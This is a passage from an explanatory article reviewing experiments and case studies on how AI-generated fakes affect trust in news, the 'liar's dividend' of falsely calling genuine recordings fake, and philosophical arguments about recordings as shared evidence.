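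Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and were asked which were made with AI. They could answer left, right, both or none, so guessing would score 25 percent. They scored 28 percent. The control group saw the same pairs, but with each fake replaced by the original photograph it was made from, and had to say in which country each photograph was taken. They scored 88.4 percent. The two quizzes took about the same time and used nearly the same images, but only participants who took the first learned that they could not tell real pictures from fake ones.

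It worried them. Concern about disinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations, even though the average was already close to the top of the scale. Trust fell, but much less. Readers had rated each outlet from 0 to 3:

| Outlet | Average in control group | Change after AI quiz | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
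| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

For SZ, the change is equivalent to about two in every hundred readers moving down one step. These figures come from slides dated July 2026, which give the fall as 0.05 standard deviations. The abstract of an earlier working paper with the same title (Campante and colleagues, 2025) gave it as 0.1. The two numbers probably measure different things. The fall was about 0.05 standard deviations for each outlet alone, but an index combining the outlets fell by 0.037 points, or about 0.09 standard deviations (one standard deviation was 0.397 points).

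Yet the same readers made 2.5 percent more daily visits to SZ than the control group in the three days after the quiz. This effect shrank over the next few weeks until it was indistinguishable from zero. After five months, their subscription rate was 1.1 percentage points higher; roughly 3 in 100 of those who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with 4 in 100 control subscribers. Both estimates are imprecise. The standard errors are consistent with an increase in visits of anywhere from almost zero to nearly 5 percent, and a gain in retention of between 0.3 and 2.1 points.

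Campante started with an economist's hunch that trustworthiness becomes valuable when it is scarce, and wondered whether the quiz would make people more willing to pay for news they trust, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. The AI quiz made no difference to what readers said in the survey they would pay, so the only support for the hunch comes from their behavior.

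The effect on concern may not have lasted. In a second survey in February 2026, concern was nearly the same in the treatment and control groups (a difference of −0.017 standard deviations, p = .767), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the original one. However, this survey used a different and much smaller sample, so it does not show that the first group's concern faded. Trust in SZ did not differ between the groups either, but it averaged 2.997 out of 3, so it could hardly have risen.

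### Why trust can fall while demand rises

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Readers want to know what is true, and each outlet gives them a signal of the truth with some error. The greater the variance of that error, the less reliable the outlet and the lower the demand for it. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of ordinary sources. A careful outlet can check material before publishing it, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

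In an invented example, the careful outlet starts with a variance of 1 and its rival with 3, and Δ is 4. If the careful outlet had no defence (α = 1), the variances would become 5 and 7. The rival would go from three times as noisy as the careful outlet to only 1.4 times, so readers would have less reason to pay for the careful one. With α = 0.25, the variances become 2 and 7. The careful outlet is less reliable than before, and readers are right to trust it a little less. Demand for it can still rise, because its rival has got worse faster and is now 3.5 times as noisy.

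The model fits the pattern, but the experiment did not test its central step. The model predicts that readers would come to see SZ as better protected against fakes than other sources, and therefore lose less trust in it. Measured in standard deviations, however, they lost about as much trust in SZ as in X or Bild. The raw changes are slightly smaller for SZ, but they are hard to compare because one outlet scores near the top of the scale and another near the bottom. Another possible explanation is that readers appreciated a newspaper that taught them something useful.

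### Cynicism or scepticism

Vaccari and Chadwick's fear of cynicism came up again during the midterms. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, warned that voters who no longer know what to believe may decide to believe nothing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and may lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

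Behaviour can help distinguish this cynicism from healthy scepticism, which a trust rating alone cannot do. Cynics, who think no source is worth the effort, should read less news or at least not seek out better news, while sceptics should rely more on the sources they think are more accurate. The SZ readers trusted every outlet slightly less, which on its own looks like the beginning of cynicism, but they then read more of a newspaper with a good record and cancelled it less often. On balance that is scepticism, so a small drop in trust, such as the one Vaccari and Chadwick inferred, need not be a sign of harm.

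It is doubtful how far this finding extends beyond SZ's readers. Nearly all of them subscribed to a serious newspaper and gave it almost the highest possible rating, so they already had a newspaper to turn to when the quiz unsettled them. People who get political news from social media and trust no newspaper may react quite differently, and the 2020 experiment measured trust in news on social media. Even within the sample, the extra visits came from heavy readers. Light readers showed no increase, but they visited so rarely that a rise of 2.5 percent would not have been detectable. The study also did not measure what people shared, which is where Vaccari and Chadwick expected cynicism to cause harm.

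The same researchers have since run a larger trial with SZ, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). In September 2025 they planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. They would email one group an article and quiz on how to spot AI-generated videos, email another an unrelated article, and send the third no email. Comparing the first two groups would show whether readers also return to the newspaper when they are taught to recognise fakes, rather than only shown that they can't. The registry has no results for the trial.

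## False claims that real recordings are fake

Deepfake technology can cause harm even without a fake video, because once people know that video can be faked, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and hope to be believed. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) called this advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. Vaccari and Chadwick had a similar worry, but their experiment could not test it because every recording in it was fake.

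The idea combines three claims that need separate evidence: people doubt genuine recordings, liars benefit from this doubt, and society loses a kind of evidence that opposing sides can both accept. People can doubt a genuine recording even when no liar encourages them to. In January 2021, for instance, Donald Trump posted a video in which he conceded the election. Some of his supporters suggested that it was a deepfake, as Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) recount in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*.

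### Doubt about genuine recordings

Ternovski and colleagues ran two experiments in 2020 to test whether warnings about deepfakes make people distrust real videos. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a genuine recording and half saw a deepfake. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. Everyone then rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that the video was fake.

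The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the genuine video. The two effects did not differ significantly. The warning made people more suspicious of both versions, but they could not tell the two apart with or without it.

The second experiment used a real clip from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for a Republican. All 1,925 participants knew his party. The warning increased the share who thought the clip was fake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent, and reduced the share who said that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

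The warning stood directly above the video, and a sensible participant could have taken it as a hint that the video was fake. A news report about deepfakes read a week earlier would presumably have less effect, though people may also read many such reports. The result is still awkward for BuzzFeed, whose Obama video was meant as such a warning. It also shows a danger that the 2020 experiment was not designed to detect. Among those who saw the Romney clip, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed that it was fake fell from 45.9 to 40.6 percent after the warning, and on balance people became more convinced of something false rather than less certain.

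Falsely calling a single video a deepfake can have a similar effect. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It’s Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, a European Union politician, speaking about climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the video a deepfake, others read one that said it contained inaccurate claims, and the rest read neither.

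Both fact-checks made the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. In a pretest with 108 people, average credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the one alleging inaccuracy and 3.78 after the one alleging fakery. In the main experiment, the deepfake allegation reduced credibility no more than the inaccuracy allegation did, and participants found the deepfake allegation less believable. Support for the climate policy did not change. The group that read the deepfake allegation rated the video significantly lower than two of the three groups that had read no fact-check, but not the third.

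Doubts like these also appear outside experiments. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, analysed 1,231 tweets about deepfakes from the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Sixty tweets called real footage fake, while only 11 correctly identified a deepfake. In 85 tweets, fear of deepfakes had undermined the writer's trust in footage from the war. One genuine video that was often called fake showed Vladimir Putin's hand, which seemed to pass through a microphone because of a glitch. Some people took the glitch as proof that he was ill or in hiding.

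These counts cannot show how common such doubt was. Twomey and colleagues found the tweets by searching for "deepfake", so their sample leaves out people who believed what they saw. Warnings also seem to have helped during the war. Ukraine's government had warned of a fake of President Zelensky surrendering, and when a crude one appeared in March 2022, many people on Twitter wrote that they had expected it.

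Early in the war that began in Sudan in April 2023, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that videos of him alive were AI-generated. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed 378 people who had seen such a video. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that 47.4 percent of them distrusted it or were unsure. But AI was only one of the explanations in circulation, and others said that the man in the videos was a twin or a humanoid robot.

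### Whether liars profit

The main evidence that false denials help politicians comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read about it and others watched the video.

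In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story or video was fake. The researchers wrote two versions of this claim, one stressing how hard it has become to know what is true and the other blaming political opponents and appealing to supporters. The fifth experiment compared the first version with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into an index.

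| How people learned of the scandal | False claim | Compared with | Change in support (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Truth is hard to know | Silence | +0.17 |
| Text | Opponents are to blame | Silence | +0.21 |
| Video, 2021 | Either version | Silence | Not significant |
| Video, 2022 | Truth is hard to know | Silence | Not significant |
| Video, 2022 | Opponents are to blame | Silence | +0.14 |
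| Text | Truth is hard to know | Apology | +0.10 |
| Text | Truth is hard to know | Plain denial | +0.06 (not significant) |

Politicians gained a fairly large amount of support from a single short false claim about a written story. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people said they would not support the politician when the politician stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent after a false claim. But politicians were denying written stories long before deepfakes existed. False claims about video, where the liar's dividend was supposed to be new, worked in only one of four tests.

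That one success may still be real. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, it would remain statistically significant after a correction for four tests. The 2021 experiment had only about 420 viewers in each video group, so it would have missed an effect of 0.14 about half the time. Schiff and colleagues also suggest why the claim might have worked better in 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent, and the 2022 experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger.

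The difference in effect between calling a story misinformation and simply denying it was too small to distinguish from chance. This is the most telling comparison for the liar's dividend, because if the existence of fakes helps liars, calling a story misinformation should work better than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may themselves have become more effective now that people know about fakes, which their experiment could not test.

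It is also unclear why the claims worked. When participants in the last experiment were asked whether the politician had really made the remark, 44 percent believed it if the politician had not responded, compared with 35 or 36 percent after a false claim. Earlier experiments had asked a vaguer question and found no significant change in belief. Schiff and colleagues declined to run a mediation analysis, the method Vaccari and Chadwick had used, because they did not find its assumptions credible enough.

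In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it premature to conclude that video resists false denials. In early 2024 they showed each of 182 Germans, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine seeing it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

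Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 after the apology. The difference of 1.22 points, or roughly 0.9 standard deviations, is about nine times what Schiff and colleagues found when they compared a false claim with an apology. The scandal may explain part of the gap between the studies, because being drunk at work bears directly on fitness to lead. The participants also had no party loyalty to these politicians and could not vote for them.

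The larger problem is that the study compared the false claim with an apology, which probably lowered the politician's ratings because it confirmed that the video was genuine and all but admitted the offence. Without a group in which the politician said nothing, nobody can tell how much of the gap arose because the lie helped and how much because the apology hurt. A plain denial might also have worked as well as claiming that the video was fake.

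The researchers' own figures suggest that most of the gain did not come from people thinking the video was fake. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), the deepfake claim raised suspicion by 0.94 points compared with the apology. Each additional point of suspicion went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. The indirect effect is the product:

0.94 × 0.22 ≈ 0.20

The 0.20 is about a sixth of the total gain of 1.22, and even that is doubtful. The researchers randomly assigned the statements but not the suspicion, the same problem that weakened the 2020 trust estimate. Someone who found the politician likeable may have been more willing to believe the excuse.

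The deepfake claim made people more suspicious of real footage than the apology did, but some were suspicious even after the apology. Among those who saw the Texan politician, average suspicion was 4.09, close to "undecided", after they read an apology presented as his own admission.

A false claim of this kind made outside the laboratory was less successful. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a genuine leaked recording of him in conversation was AI-generated. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that 91.4 percent expressed distrust of it, while 1.9 percent accepted it. Mockery is probably overrepresented among the most-liked replies, so the true balance may have been less lopsided.

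The most common objection was that AI could not have made the recording, which contained inside jokes, local slang and people talking over one another. That was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it is much weaker now. Many replies also mentioned Ardol's poor reputation. Judging by his case and Hemedti's, the audience's wish for the denial to be true seems to matter a great deal. Many people hoped Hemedti was dead, but few wanted Ardol cleared.

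### Recordings as shared evidence

The broadest worry is that people will stop accepting recordings as proof. Pawelec (2022) explains in *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* that citizens need some agreed facts to deliberate about what to do and to hold their representatives to account, and that the mere existence of deepfakes gives politicians a way to deny inconvenient facts.

The philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings help keep testimony, or what people tell one another, reliable. A recording can correct a false account, as the 2002 footage of Romney could if someone denied that he had ever supported abortion rights. The possibility of being recorded also encourages people to tell the truth. If people stop trusting recordings, testimony may become less reliable, even about events that no one recorded.

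Don Fallis, another philosopher, argues that a video carries information about an event to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. Convincing fakes make such videos more likely to exist when the event did not happen, so viewers learn less even from genuine ones.

An invented example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a politician took a bribe. If the politician did, there is a 50 percent chance that a video of it will appear. If not, the chance of a convincing fake is 0.1 percent when fakes are difficult to make and 5 percent when they are easy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt after seeing a video is:

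- **Fakes are difficult:** (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 98 percent
- **Fakes are easy:** (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53 percent

A viewer who cannot tell fake videos from real ones has good reason to feel some doubt about genuine recordings. A guilty politician can benefit from this doubt without misleading anyone about how common fakes are.

Joshua Habgood-Coote replies that trust in recordings never rested on the technology alone. People have always manipulated photographs and film. Recordings were reliable because of social practices, such as checking where a picture came from and punishing those who passed off fakes as real. If those practices hold, better fakes need not cause a collapse of knowledge.

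We can add this reply to the example above by supposing that the video appears in a newspaper that publishes every genuine video it receives but catches 98 percent of fakes. The chance that it publishes a fake then falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, and the probability of guilt returns to 98 percent. Fallis is therefore right about a video from an unknown account, but Habgood-Coote is right when the video comes from a careful source. In the Süddeutsche Zeitung study, readers visited their newspaper more often after failing to spot AI pictures, which is at least consistent with people turning to careful sources.

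Chesney and Citron's opening example also fits Habgood-Coote's argument better than it fits their own fears. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, to show her tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed the fake, but journalists could debunk it quickly because the original was easy to find.

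These practices can fail, though, and checking the source helps less when official sources spread fakes. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and according to Ternovski and colleagues the arresting officer had relied on his "naked eye". Sudan's national television promoted an AI-generated recording as genuine. In January 2026 a White House account posted an altered photograph of a protester that darkened her skin and showed her in tears, as The American Prospect reported in *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

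The same article describes a recent case in which people dismissed genuine videos as fake. The videos showed Alex Pretti's confrontation with immigration officers days before his fatal encounter with them in Minneapolis. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a university project on data integrity, warned that courts and the public struggle to function if they cannot trust visual evidence. The example shows that such dismissals happen, but not how many people believed them or whether they changed anyone's view of Pretti's death.

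The experiments provide little evidence that one false denial damages trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found that trust was not significantly lower after a false denial than after silence. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, but that may be because the apology raised trust by confirming what journalists had reported. Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between a false denial and an apology. People in their experiment who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but they may have suspected the video because they already distrusted the media.

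Trust in the media is also an indirect measure of Rini's worry. A more direct test would be whether people on opposite sides of a dispute still accept the same recording. The nearest evidence is about scandals reported in text. When politicians blamed their opponents, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among members of their own party and by 0.17 among members of the other, which does not show the two parties diverging.
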